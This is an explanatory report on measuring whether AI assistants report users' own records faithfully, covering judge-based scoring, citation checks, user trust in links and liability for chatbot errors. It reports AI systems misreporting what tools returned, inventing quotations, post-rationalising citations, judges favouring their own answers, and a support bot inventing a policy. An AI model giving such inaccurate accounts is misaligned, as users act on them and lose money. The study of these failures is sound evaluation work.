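With the plumber's bill, a scorer that expects $460 and treats $520 as wrong could mark down the reply "You paid $460, which is the $520 invoice less a $60 credit." That reply is better than the bare figure because the user can see where the $460 came from. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their rules need to distinguish a contradiction from a value mentioned as background. Conversely, if a reply gave $460 but invented a $75 charge for parts, the scorer might miss the charge because nobody had put it on the list.

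### Grading by the worst error

A score that counts claims penalizes a wrong invoice date as much as a wrong payment, although the payment matters far more to the user. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) instead grades an error by its consequences. It tested 12 voice agents, which handle requests by phone, on 213 scenarios involving airline bookings, healthcare staff services and IT support. A simulated caller went through each scenario five times with each agent.

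An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read each conversation together with the agent's instructions and everything its tools had returned. It looked for five kinds of failure:

- using a made-up value in a tool call
- misreporting what a tool returned
- breaking a policy
- acting on an ambiguous request without asking
- stating something that had no source

For each kind, it gave a 3 if there was no problem, a 2 if the problem was minor or doubtful, and a 1 if it could materially affect the caller. Misstating a fee, balance or eligibility rule that the caller could act on gets a 1. The whole conversation gets the lowest of its five ratings, so accurate details cannot make up for a serious mistake.

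Across all 12 agents, 43.5% of conversations scored a 1, 32.0% a 2 and 24.4% a 3. The 43.5% includes other serious failures besides misstated balances, such as making an irreversible change without the confirmation that company policy requires. Bogavelli and colleagues count a 2 as a pass, which is lenient, but they argue that requiring a 3 would fail most conversations and make the agents hard to tell apart.

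They also checked whether each conversation left the company's database in the right state. GPT-Realtime-1.5 did so 74% of the time, the best result of the 12, but its average faithfulness score was only 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent can change a flight correctly but misquote the fee, and a company that checked only its booking records would not find out until the customer complained.

On a phone call, an agent may retrieve the correct confirmation code but mispronounce one character, and the caller has no way of noticing. A separate judge therefore listened to the recordings.

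Rating an answer by its worst error gives an agent that misstates one fee the same mark as one that misstates five. Like claim-by-claim scoring, it would also miss a credit note that the agent never looked up, because the judge checks answers only against what the tools returned.

### How reliable the judges are

Bogavelli and colleagues compared their faithfulness judge with two linguists on 63 conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the judge's agreement with the linguists was 0.84, higher than the linguists' agreement with each other, 0.74. But the linguists had found it hard to spot subtle errors in long transcripts unaided, so they read analyses by three candidate judges before giving their ratings. Although they did not know which model had written which analysis, reading the analyses may have moved their ratings towards the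 judge's.

Roig cites a less encouraging check of Ragas, in which the average correlation between its scores and human ratings was only 0.55.

Using the same model to answer and to judge, as Sutradhar and colleagues did, adds another possible error. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, measured whether models favour their own work. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then rated all the answers, and three people also rated each answer. A model might give its own answers higher marks simply because they are better, so the researchers used the human ratings to allow for quality. In simplified form, their equation is:

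judge's score = a + b × human score + c, where c applies only if the judge wrote the answer

The value of c is the judge's bias towards its own answers. In an invented example, a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other. The full equation also has a term for answers by models from the same developer's family.

The real effects were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The bias varied with the quality being rated. When rating faithfulness, Mistral Large favoured its own answers more than it did on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers unusually harshly. All these models are old, and current ones may behave differently.

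Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that a bias of about 0.02 can change a ranking when all the scores are high. The faithfulness scores of ReAct and Onyx differed by about 0.02 for each team. Both systems ran on GPT-5.4, so any bias should have affected them about equally. If one had run on a model from another company, scores from a GPT-5.4 judge could not have shown which was more faithful. A judge from a third company would be better, and a panel of several judges would be better still.

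### Warning users about unsupported answers

An assistant could use a judge to warn users about unsupported answers as they appear. To be useful, the judge would have to raise few false alarms.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested how well models can do this. Each detector read a question, the retrieved text and an answer, and estimated the probability that the text did not support the answer. One detector, a small model trained for the task, wrote out its reasoning first. At its normal setting, it caught 82.9% of unsupported answers but also flagged 17.3% of supported ones. When the researchers raised the threshold until it flagged only 1% of supported answers, it caught 35.4% of unsupported ones. On a set of questions about company finances, its catch rate fell from 76.0% to 5.0%.

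Suppose 50 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are unsupported and the average rates apply. At the normal setting, the detector would catch about 41 of the 50 and raise about 164 false alarms, so only one warning in five would be right. At the strict setting, it would catch about 18 and raise about 10 false alarms. Most of its warnings would be right, but about 32 unsupported answers would reach the user without a warning.

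Reasoning generally made the detectors more accurate overall. But when they were allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of sound answers, they usually caught more errors without it. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. As a detector reasons, its estimate of the chance of an error tends to move towards 0% or 100%, even when its verdict is wrong. Raising the threshold for flagging an answer can remove a false alarm rated at 60%, but not one rated at 99%.

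One exception was questions about Covid-19, where the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers at the 1% limit with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Averaging the two estimates raised this to 79.2%, and the average also did well on the other sets of questions. A developer can therefore run the model both ways and average the results, at extra cost, but should choose the threshold using the kind of records the assistant will read.

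### Why public leaderboards are a poor guide

Two well-known leaderboards rank models by how closely they keep to a text. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding tests models on answering questions from a document, and the software company Vectara's leaderboard tests them on summarising documents. Both help in choosing a model that won't embellish what it reads. But both leaderboards supply the text, so they cannot measure whether an assistant finds the right record in a user's inbox.

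In a test of that kind, "The invoice is for $520" should get full marks, although it does not tell the user what they paid. A test built on one clean document also leaves out other emails an inbox may hold, such as an old quote, a reminder and three copies of the invoice in one thread.

Models may also have learned some of the public text in training, as they had with Wikipedia in Ryan and colleagues' tests, so they may do worse on private records than their scores on public text suggest.

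A company can get a better idea by adapting Roig's method. It could fill a test account with invented quotes, invoices, credit notes, refunds and payments, connect its assistant in the usual way, and ask questions whose answers it already knows. Some questions should be about purchases that never happened. This would test the connector and the search as well as the model, without exposing anyone's real records.

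### What each measure detects

The table compares the measures on seven kinds of error. The second column is for the faithfulness score, and the third is for completeness and soundness used together.

| Error | Share of claims supported (Sutradhar and colleagues) | Comparison with the right answer (Sutradhar and colleagues) | Questions built from known facts (Roig) | Rating by worst error (Bogavelli and colleagues) |
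|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search misses a record that changes the answer | No, if the answer keeps to what was found | Yes | Yes, if the test includes the search | No |
| The model misreads a figure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model fabricates an amount | Yes | Only if it conflicts with the right answer | Yes | Yes |
| The answer relies on an outdated record | Usually not, because that record supports it | Yes | Only if the documents include revisions | Only if the tools also returned the newer record |
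| The total is wrong | Only if the judge checks the sum | Yes | Yes | Only if the judge checks the sum |
| The answer leaves out an important point | No | Yes | Only if the question asks for a full list | Only if the tools returned it |
| The assistant declines an answerable question | No | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

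## Checking citations to a user's own records

Someone who asks an assistant about their own records can usually check the answer only through the links under it, because they have no answer key or faithfulness score. The links help if each one leads to a record that supports the claim it is cited for.

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on the kind of document search a journalist might do. NotebookLM searches the documents a user uploads and attaches citations to its answers.

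### A reporting task with 300 documents

The researchers collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They wrote five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to a point-by-point account, with page numbers, of one court case. They asked each tool every question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted at most 100.

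One researcher checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence for hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that the documents did not support. For each one, the researcher recorded whether it started from a true or a false prompt, what kind of error it was (such as a wrong number or date), and how serious it was. Mild hallucinations added a doubtful detail to correct information, moderate ones were false but plausible, and alarming ones were badly distorted or invented.

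| Tool | Answers with a hallucination | Average number in those answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 4 of 10 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 15 | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 | 3 |

30% of the answers contained at least one hallucination. Half of the hallucinations were moderate and 14% were alarming. Almost all the hallucinations fell under "miscellaneous", because the scheme's other categories covered errors such as wrong numbers and dates. The tools invented several quotations, but most often they stated an interpretation as fact. They described an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated who it was for, and they presented a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers as fact.

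The same thing could easily happen with an inbox. If a plumber writes, "I'd probably think about a new boiler next year," an assistant might report, "Your boiler needs replacing next year." The link would open a real email that mentions a new boiler and next year, so a user who only skimmed it would probably accept the claim.

Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's citations for its lower error rate. They may be right, but the tools also used different models and handled documents differently, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the citations. The numbers are also so small that two more faulty answers would have doubled NotebookLM's rate. And a citation did not prevent one of ChatGPT's worst errors. It presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy and cited a document that contained no such claim.

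### Four ways to check a citation

Suppose an assistant replies, "You paid the plumber $520," links to the invoice and quotes the words "Total due: $520". There are four ways to check the citation:

1. Open the link and confirm that it leads to the invoice.
2. Search the invoice for the exact words of the quotation.
3. Have a model judge whether the quoted passage supports the whole claim.
4. Remove the invoice, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes.

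The citation passes the link and quotation checks but fails the support check, because an invoice does not show that a payment was made. The answer would probably change if the invoice were missing, but that would show only that the model had used the invoice, not that it had interpreted it correctly.

Software can check a link without a language model by requesting the address and seeing whether a page comes back. This check can wrongly pass links to private records, because a site may return a sign-in page when the login has expired, and an email link may open the inbox instead of the message. A safer check would compare the record's identifier, sender and date with the ones the assistant used.

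A working link is weak evidence that a claim is right. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with links to public web pages. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but only 48% of its cited claims passed. The scoring was strict, since a claim failed if the judge was uncertain.

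The share of supported claims also fell as the models searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained just as reliable. An assistant that searches an inbox dozens of times for a long summary may therefore need more checking than one that looks up a single booking, even though its links will look equally good.

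### Exact quotations that leave something out

Checking for an exact match would have exposed the email that Bard invented for Kevin Roose, because the quoted words were not in the linked newsletter. Current models rarely invent quotes when told to quote word for word, but they often quote too little.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 medical questions and told them to attach an exact quotation from clinical guidelines to every claim. The table gives the results for five of the models as shares of all their claims. The last column also counts claims whose missing evidence an LLM judge found elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

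| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Fully supported after a wider search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy. The passage it quoted recommended the aspirin but did not mention the 12th week. Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so each quotation had more to support, but Opus 5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length. Most models improved when the instructions required the quotation to cover every point in the sentence.

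The last column suggests that the larger models usually had evidence for what they wrote but did not show enough of it. A user can't tell from the answer whether the model had that evidence. If an assistant writes, "You paid the plumber $460 on 20 March," and quotes only "$460.00", the user still has to open the statement to confirm the date and the recipient.

Zhang and colleagues also accepted quotations that replaced words in the middle with an ellipsis. This is reasonable for a long medical sentence but risky for a promise about money. "We will refund $60 if you return the old valve by Friday" could become "We will refund $60 ... by Friday", which passes the check but omits the condition that you return the valve.

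### How well models judge support

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, similarly distinguishes between whether a case exists and whether it supports the argument. Looking up a case in a database can often expose an invented one, but to tell whether a real case supports the argument, a checker has to read the passage and compare it with the claim.

Some checkers use an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and others use an LLM judge. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and web sources. They deliberately introduced errors, such as a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, linked to a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. A panel of six models, including two of the judges being tested, drafted the answer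 key, and a person reviewed every verdict in it.

The judges' F1 scores for deciding whether a source supported a claim ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with no reliable difference between them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest but cost over 20 times as much per decision as GPT-5-mini, which scored 0.71. Only about 115 of the 624 sources supported their claims. A judge that approved 115 citations and was right about 86 of them would score 0.75, but it would also accept 29 bad citations and reject 29 good ones. Ordinary citations should be easier to judge than the ones tested.

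Judges with similar scores also differed in how lenient they were. When checking claims about a bank account, a more lenient judge would let through more unsupported claims but attach fewer needless warnings. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) says that a majority vote does not settle how strict to be, because it only averages the judges' different standards. Its remedy is to compare the judges' verdicts with known right answers. For personal records, a company could get those answers from a test account filled with invented invoices and payments. It would also need to allow for some judges' bias towards their own answers.

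### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually summarise the support check with two figures, citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) defines precision as the share of citations that support their statement. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automated both measures with an entailment model.

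Suppose an assistant answers a question about the plumber with four statements and five citations:

| Statement | Cited records | Do they fully support it? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---:|
| The plumber quoted $480. | Quote | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The invoice was for $520. | Invoice, quote | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| A $60 credit reduced the bill to $460. | Invoice, credit note | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| You paid by card on 20 March. | None | No | None |

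Citations fully support three of the four statements, so recall is 75%. Four of the five citations count, so precision is 80%. The statement about the card payment is true, but it lowers recall because it has no citation for the user to open.

The last column follows ALCE's rule for statements with several citations. A citation fails if it does not support the statement by itself and the other citations are enough without it. The quote fails for the statement about the invoice. For the statement about the credit, neither record is enough alone, but together they give $520 less $60, which is $460, so both count. A checker that tested every citation separately would reject both and report a precision of 40%. ALCE also fails every citation attached to a statement that is not fully supported, even if the citation supports part of it.

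Like a faithfulness score, neither figure measures whether the answer is correct, so Gao and colleagues scored correctness separately.

"Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations" (2023) found that even the best models' citations failed to fully support their answers about half the time on a set of everyday "how" and "why" questions. Models have improved since, but results from Onweller and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues suggest that full support is still far from routine. The studies used different documents and scoring rules, so comparing their percentages does not show how much models have improved.

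### When the model cites a record it did not use

A citation can support a claim even if the model got the claim from somewhere else. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. It defines a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also influenced it. This is stricter than the faithfulness scores that measure only support.

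Researchers tested whether the model Command R+ cites the documents it actually used. They copied a few words from its answer into a document it had not cited, then asked the question again. If the citation moved to the altered document, the model had probably matched words instead of tracking where its information came from. It cited the altered document in up to 57% of cases when that document was relevant to the question, and in 12% when it was chosen at random.

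Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared the results with a control that had no planted text. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article was still available.

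The planted words led the model to cite the altered document in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on a set of web documents. These figures are not directly comparable with the 57%, because the models and counting rules differed. The comparison with unaltered documents also revealed a flaw in one version of the test. When the model had already cited a document for another sentence, it cited that document again 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and every time without them.

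Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. None showed a clear improvement in its citations. This suggests that training an assistant only to give the correct account balance won't also improve its links to the user's records.

An assistant that chooses citations by matching words could cite the wrong email for the claim "The invoice was for $520." It might link to a later email that reads, "Did you get my $520 invoice?" The user would open a real email about the right bill, but not the invoice itself.

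### Citations added after the answer

Some systems write the whole answer, then search for something to cite. Wallat and colleagues consider such citations unfaithful by design because they cannot show how the model reached its answer.

Citations added after an answer is written can still be useful if they support the claim, but they don't always. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer factual questions from memory, then attached the closest matching passage to each statement. The answers were almost as accurate as those ChatGPT wrote when given the passages first, but citation recall (the share of statements fully supported by their citations) was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6%.

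*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result for citations added after the answer is written. It compares eight methods, nearly all running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Reviewers found that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written during the answer. On one fact-checking dataset, citations written during the answer scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the expected sources. Citations added afterwards scored 75% for correctness and covered 74% of the expected sources.

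For a person checking a bill, whether the cited record supports the answer matters more than how the model found the answer. A card statement that shows $460 establishes what they paid, even if the model took the figure from a receipt. Searching the records after drafting the answer could also turn up a credit note or payment that contradicts it. But if the draft is wrong, a search for the text most similar to it will tend to return records that resemble the mistake. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) notes that the closest match is not necessarily the best evidence.

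An engineer trying to fix a wrong answer does need to know which record the model used. *SelfCite* (2025) measures this by removing the cited sentences and calculating how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement:

drop = log P(statement, given all the text) − log P(statement, given the text without the cited sentences)

Suppose a model has a probability of 0.8 of writing "You paid $460" when it can see the card payment and 0.1 when it cannot. Removing the payment lowers the natural log of the probability by about 2.1, which suggests that the payment mattered. If the plumber had also emailed a receipt for $460, removing the card payment might lower the probability only to 0.7, a drop of about 0.13 in the log. The card payment would still be good evidence, but the test would make it look unimportant. *SelfCite* therefore also tests whether the statement stays likely when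 the model sees only the cited sentences.

Duplicates like this are common in personal records, since a reply may quote the invoice and a reminder may repeat it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) found that removing passages one at a time was a weak test of where a claim came from. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, partly because a model could get the same fact from another source or from memory.

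Removing text can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered whether two film directors had the same nationality and cited the right two documents. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) controls for this by also removing the same amount of uncited material at random. If both removals damage the answer equally, the citations did not pick out material that mattered more to the answer.

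Personal records make one kind of post-rationalisation less likely, because a model cannot have learned in training what a particular user paid a plumber. But the model may take the figure from an earlier chat or a saved memory and then link to an email that mentions the same job.

### Totals, missing records and private links

All these methods work best when one passage can prove a claim, but no single passage can prove a total. If an assistant reports "$1,140 for 38 taxi rides", a link to one receipt supports perhaps $30 of it. Links to all 38 receipts would let a program check the sum, but would not show whether the search had missed any. To check that, the user needs to see both the full list and the query, including which accounts and dates the query covered, which words or categories it searched for, and anything it excluded.

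The removal test is more informative when a program calculates the total. Removing one $30 ride should reduce the total from $1,140 to exactly $1,110. If it doesn't, the program either left that ride out or counted it more than once. The test doesn't show whether a payment belonged in the total, so it would miss errors like counting the card payment and savings transfer as spending in the invented month of bank transactions.

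When an assistant says that something doesn't exist, such as "You have no unpaid invoices", it has no record to link to. It can only describe its search: "I searched Gmail from January to today for invoices and found four, each with a matching payment." A user who keeps some invoices in another account would then know that the search didn't cover them.

A link can also lead to a genuine record that is out of date. Zhang and colleagues make this point about medicine, where a quoted passage can fully support a claim but come from an old guideline. To catch the same problem with the plumber's $480 quote, a checker would have to search for later records about the job and show their dates.

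Anyone can check citations to public sources. Onweller and colleagues could download the pages their models cited, but they could not have opened links to emails in a stranger's inbox. Google's double-check button had a similar limitation because it searched the web. A checker for personal records has to run inside the product, with the user's permission and access to the same accounts as the assistant. If it also uses the same search, it may miss the same credit note.

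Privacy also limits what colleagues can check. A worker may forward an answer with links to a private folder that the recipients cannot open. The recipients will see that the answer has sources and may assume that someone has read them.

### Whether people open the links

People often trust an answer more because it has citations, whether or not they look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the relevant links with random ones from other people's questions.

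Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations did not raise trust more than one. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%, and this count included hovering over a citation to see its address. People who checked gave lower ratings. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or what they saw may have caused the doubts.

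*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a study of 12 students using nine assistants. The students were told to judge whether the answers were accurate, but they rarely looked at the sources. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were still above 4 out of 5. The group was small, but the result is consistent with the larger experiment.

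Spending longer on an answer may not help users much in spotting bad citations. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that participants spent more time on their first answer when it came with references, but found no evidence that they noticed when some of the links were invalid.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?*, and about 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time. Both findings could be true, since someone who checks one answer in ten does check sometimes. In interviews, one user said she would probably not click on a source if she was in a rush.

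The most common methods in the survey included looking for more information online and reading what other people had written about the topic. A user cannot use either method to check what they paid a plumber. They can only open the assistant's sources or search the account themselves.

These studies used general-knowledge questions, and people might behave differently with their own records. Checking should be easier, because people can recognise a familiar email faster than they can assess an unfamiliar website. But a link to a real message from the right plumber may be more convincing than a link to a website, even when the message does not support the claim.

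Warren and colleagues also tested source icons and confidence labels on 5,151 people. These slightly changed people's first impressions of a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Someone who asks about their own spending may never learn whether the answer was right, so the first impression could last.

Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim, not just a link. This would suit personal records well because the deciding evidence is often one line. If "Invoice, 10 March, total due $520" appeared next to the answer "You paid $520", the user could see without clicking that the assistant had found a bill rather than a payment.

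## Who bears the loss when an account is misreported

A wrong answer about an account causes no financial loss until someone acts on it. If a customer overpays a plumber by $60, the plumber will probably give it back. A bank or a card company has less reason to refund a fee when the customer's mistake began with an AI assistant.

There appears to be no published case in which an assistant's misreading of a user's account led to a bank fee or a tax bill. The first four examples below are therefore plausible but undocumented, although the bank terms in them are real.

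### From a wrong figure to a fee

Suppose an account holds $300. The assistant last read it before a $1,500 rent payment went out, so it reports $1,800, and the user schedules a $900 credit card payment. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, in the version before its November 2026 update, let the bank cover the missing $600 from a linked account, pay the bill and overdraw the account, decline the payment, or try again the next business day. The bank may charge fees if the payment overdraws the account. If the bank declines the payment, the card company may charge a late fee instead.

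A user can also incur a late fee because an assistant gives the wrong due date, or because the user learns the right date too late. Under the same agreement, customers who paid bills through outside software such as Quicken were supposed to allow at least four business days. A user who asks on Tuesday and is correctly told that a bill is due on Friday doesn't have enough time to pay it this way. Customers were responsible for any late fees on payments they had not scheduled properly.

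When an assistant reports a charge that does not exist, the user may dispute it. For example, if the assistant counts the pending and final versions of a $35 purchase as two charges, the user may ask the bank to refund one. The bank may credit the $35 while it investigates, then take it back when it finds a single purchase. The user mostly loses time, but a user who has already spent the credit could run short of money.

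Income errors can cost more. Suppose a self-employed user moves $400 a month from one of their accounts to another, and the assistant counts each transfer as earnings. That adds $4,800 to the year's income, and at a tax rate of 22% the user would overpay by $1,056. They could reclaim the money only if they noticed the error. If the assistant left out real income instead, the user would owe more tax later, usually with interest. A mortgage lender might also reject an applicant whose inflated income figure doesn't match their bank statements.

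In the closest documented example, a near miss, Andrew Bonar had begun checking whether an airline owed him compensation when he realised that Gmail's AI had shown a flight change that never happened.

### When the company's own assistant is wrong

The law is clearest when the company that holds the information also runs the assistant. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother died. According to Air Canada's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a page linked from that answer contradicted this. Moffatt applied within a week of the first booking, and the airline refused the request.

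The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading and carelessly made, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. The link to the correct policy did not help Air Canada, because the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its site against another.

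Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement fare. The tribunal awarded the difference, C$650.88, plus C$161.14 in interest and fees.

The chatbot in Moffatt v. Air Canada misstated a policy that applied to every passenger, not a record about Moffatt. Most of the tribunal's reasoning would still apply if a bank's own assistant told a customer they had $1,800 when they had $300. The customer has good reason to believe the bank about its own accounts, and the bank could hardly defend itself by arguing that its app showed the right balance on another screen.

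Air Canada also argued that its terms protected it, but that defence failed because it never gave the tribunal the relevant part. A bank might do better because it would produce its terms. Wells Fargo's agreement excluded liability for inaccurate alerts and for customers' reliance on them, and the bank's summary of its November changes does not mention that clause. A bank could write a similar exclusion for a chatbot's answers, but a court would then have to decide whether consumer law allowed it.

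A small claims tribunal decided *Moffatt*, so the decision does not bind other courts. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* therefore goes too far in describing it as establishing that companies are liable for what their AI systems say on their behalf, though two German courts took a similar view in 2026.

In May, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had given its two managing directors specialist titles they did not hold. The judgment is not yet final, according to Eckert (2026) in *Liability for AI*. The clinic argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements, according to the law firm CMS, but the court found that they broke unfair competition law. It ordered the clinic to stop making the statements, but such an order does not compensate anyone who relied on them.

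In June, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves" (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*). Liability is less clear for an answer about someone's inbox, because Google did not write the emails and the user has the originals.

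Other people could also check all these statements, unlike a statement about a customer's balance. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, told a developer that each subscription now worked on only one device. The claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and a co-founder then corrected it in public, according to PYMNTS.

US regulators have warned companies about such errors without settling who pays for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2023 report on bank chatbots that wrong answers could harm customers and put banks in breach of consumer protection law. The report is not a regulation, so a customer seeking compensation would have to rely on the underlying laws. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, raised hallucinations as a compliance concern in its 2026 oversight report and told firms to prepare for AI agents that go beyond what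 the user intended.

### When an outside assistant reads the account

If ChatGPT or Claude misreports a balance, the bank's records may be accurate, and the bank never sees the answer. Banks had terms for similar situations long before these products existed. In its agreement, Wells Fargo warned users of Quicken, QuickBooks and other approved programs that downloaded data might be out of date or omit pending transactions. It said its statements were the official record and excluded liability for losses from relying on the downloaded data. The clause covers only programs that the bank identifies, so it may not apply to ChatGPT, but a bank is likely to take a similar position at first.

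In autumn 2026, large US banks moved to restrict AI agents that can act on a customer's account. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes customers who had given an agent their username and password, which breaks the banks' terms. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi did not let outside agents log in or make transactions, and that JPMorgan would block them until its own protective tools were ready. Bank of America was limiting agents while it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorised.

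Two banks then introduced new contract terms. In November, Citi (2026) added a section to its online agreement that cautions against using outside agents and holds customers responsible for what those agents do. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that from 24 November the bank may treat requests sent through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the agreement as saying, "Your use of any AI Agent is AT YOUR OWN RISK."

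By the end of the month, JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America had all warned customers that they could be liable for an AI agent's mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). The warnings also cover hacked agents, according to Collins's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (2026). California is now examining whether such terms unfairly shift losses onto customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

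Besides safety, the banks have a financial reason to be cautious. Albu cites an estimate by Apollo's chief economist that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, and an agent that moved idle cash to better accounts could force them to pay more. The risk of a mistaken payment is still real, but the banks' financial interest is a reason to read the warnings with some care.

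The new terms change little when an assistant misreads an account. The finance features in ChatGPT and Claude cannot move money, and Citi still lets customers share read-only data through certain providers. A user who sees the wrong balance and then makes a payment has given the instruction personally, and the bank would have treated that payment as authorised before November too.

### What US payment rules cover

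The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers against unauthorised and incorrect electronic transfers. A customer generally has 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report an error on it, and the bank must investigate. The regulation does not count routine questions about an account balance as errors.

Liability is less clear when an AI agent makes a payment the customer did not want. CBA, a trade association for US retail banks, argues that the act's limits on consumers' liability may not apply. It compares the agent to a person who borrows a payment card and buys things the owner did not intend, for which the owner may be liable. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* also suggests that banks may not be liable for some losses under Regulation E or Regulation Z, which covers credit cards. The borrowed-card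 comparison is reasonable, but it comes from the industry that would otherwise pay, and an AI agent is not legally a person. Albu reports that officials think the law may need clarifying.

The plumber's bill shows how small differences in the facts could change the result. In every row below, the customer owes $460.

| What happens | Does Regulation E help the customer? |
|---|---|
| The customer tells the bank to send $460, and the bank sends $520 | Yes |
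| A thief sends $520 from the account with a stolen login | Yes, though the customer may bear part of the loss |
| The customer tells an AI agent to send $460, and it sends $520 | Unsettled |
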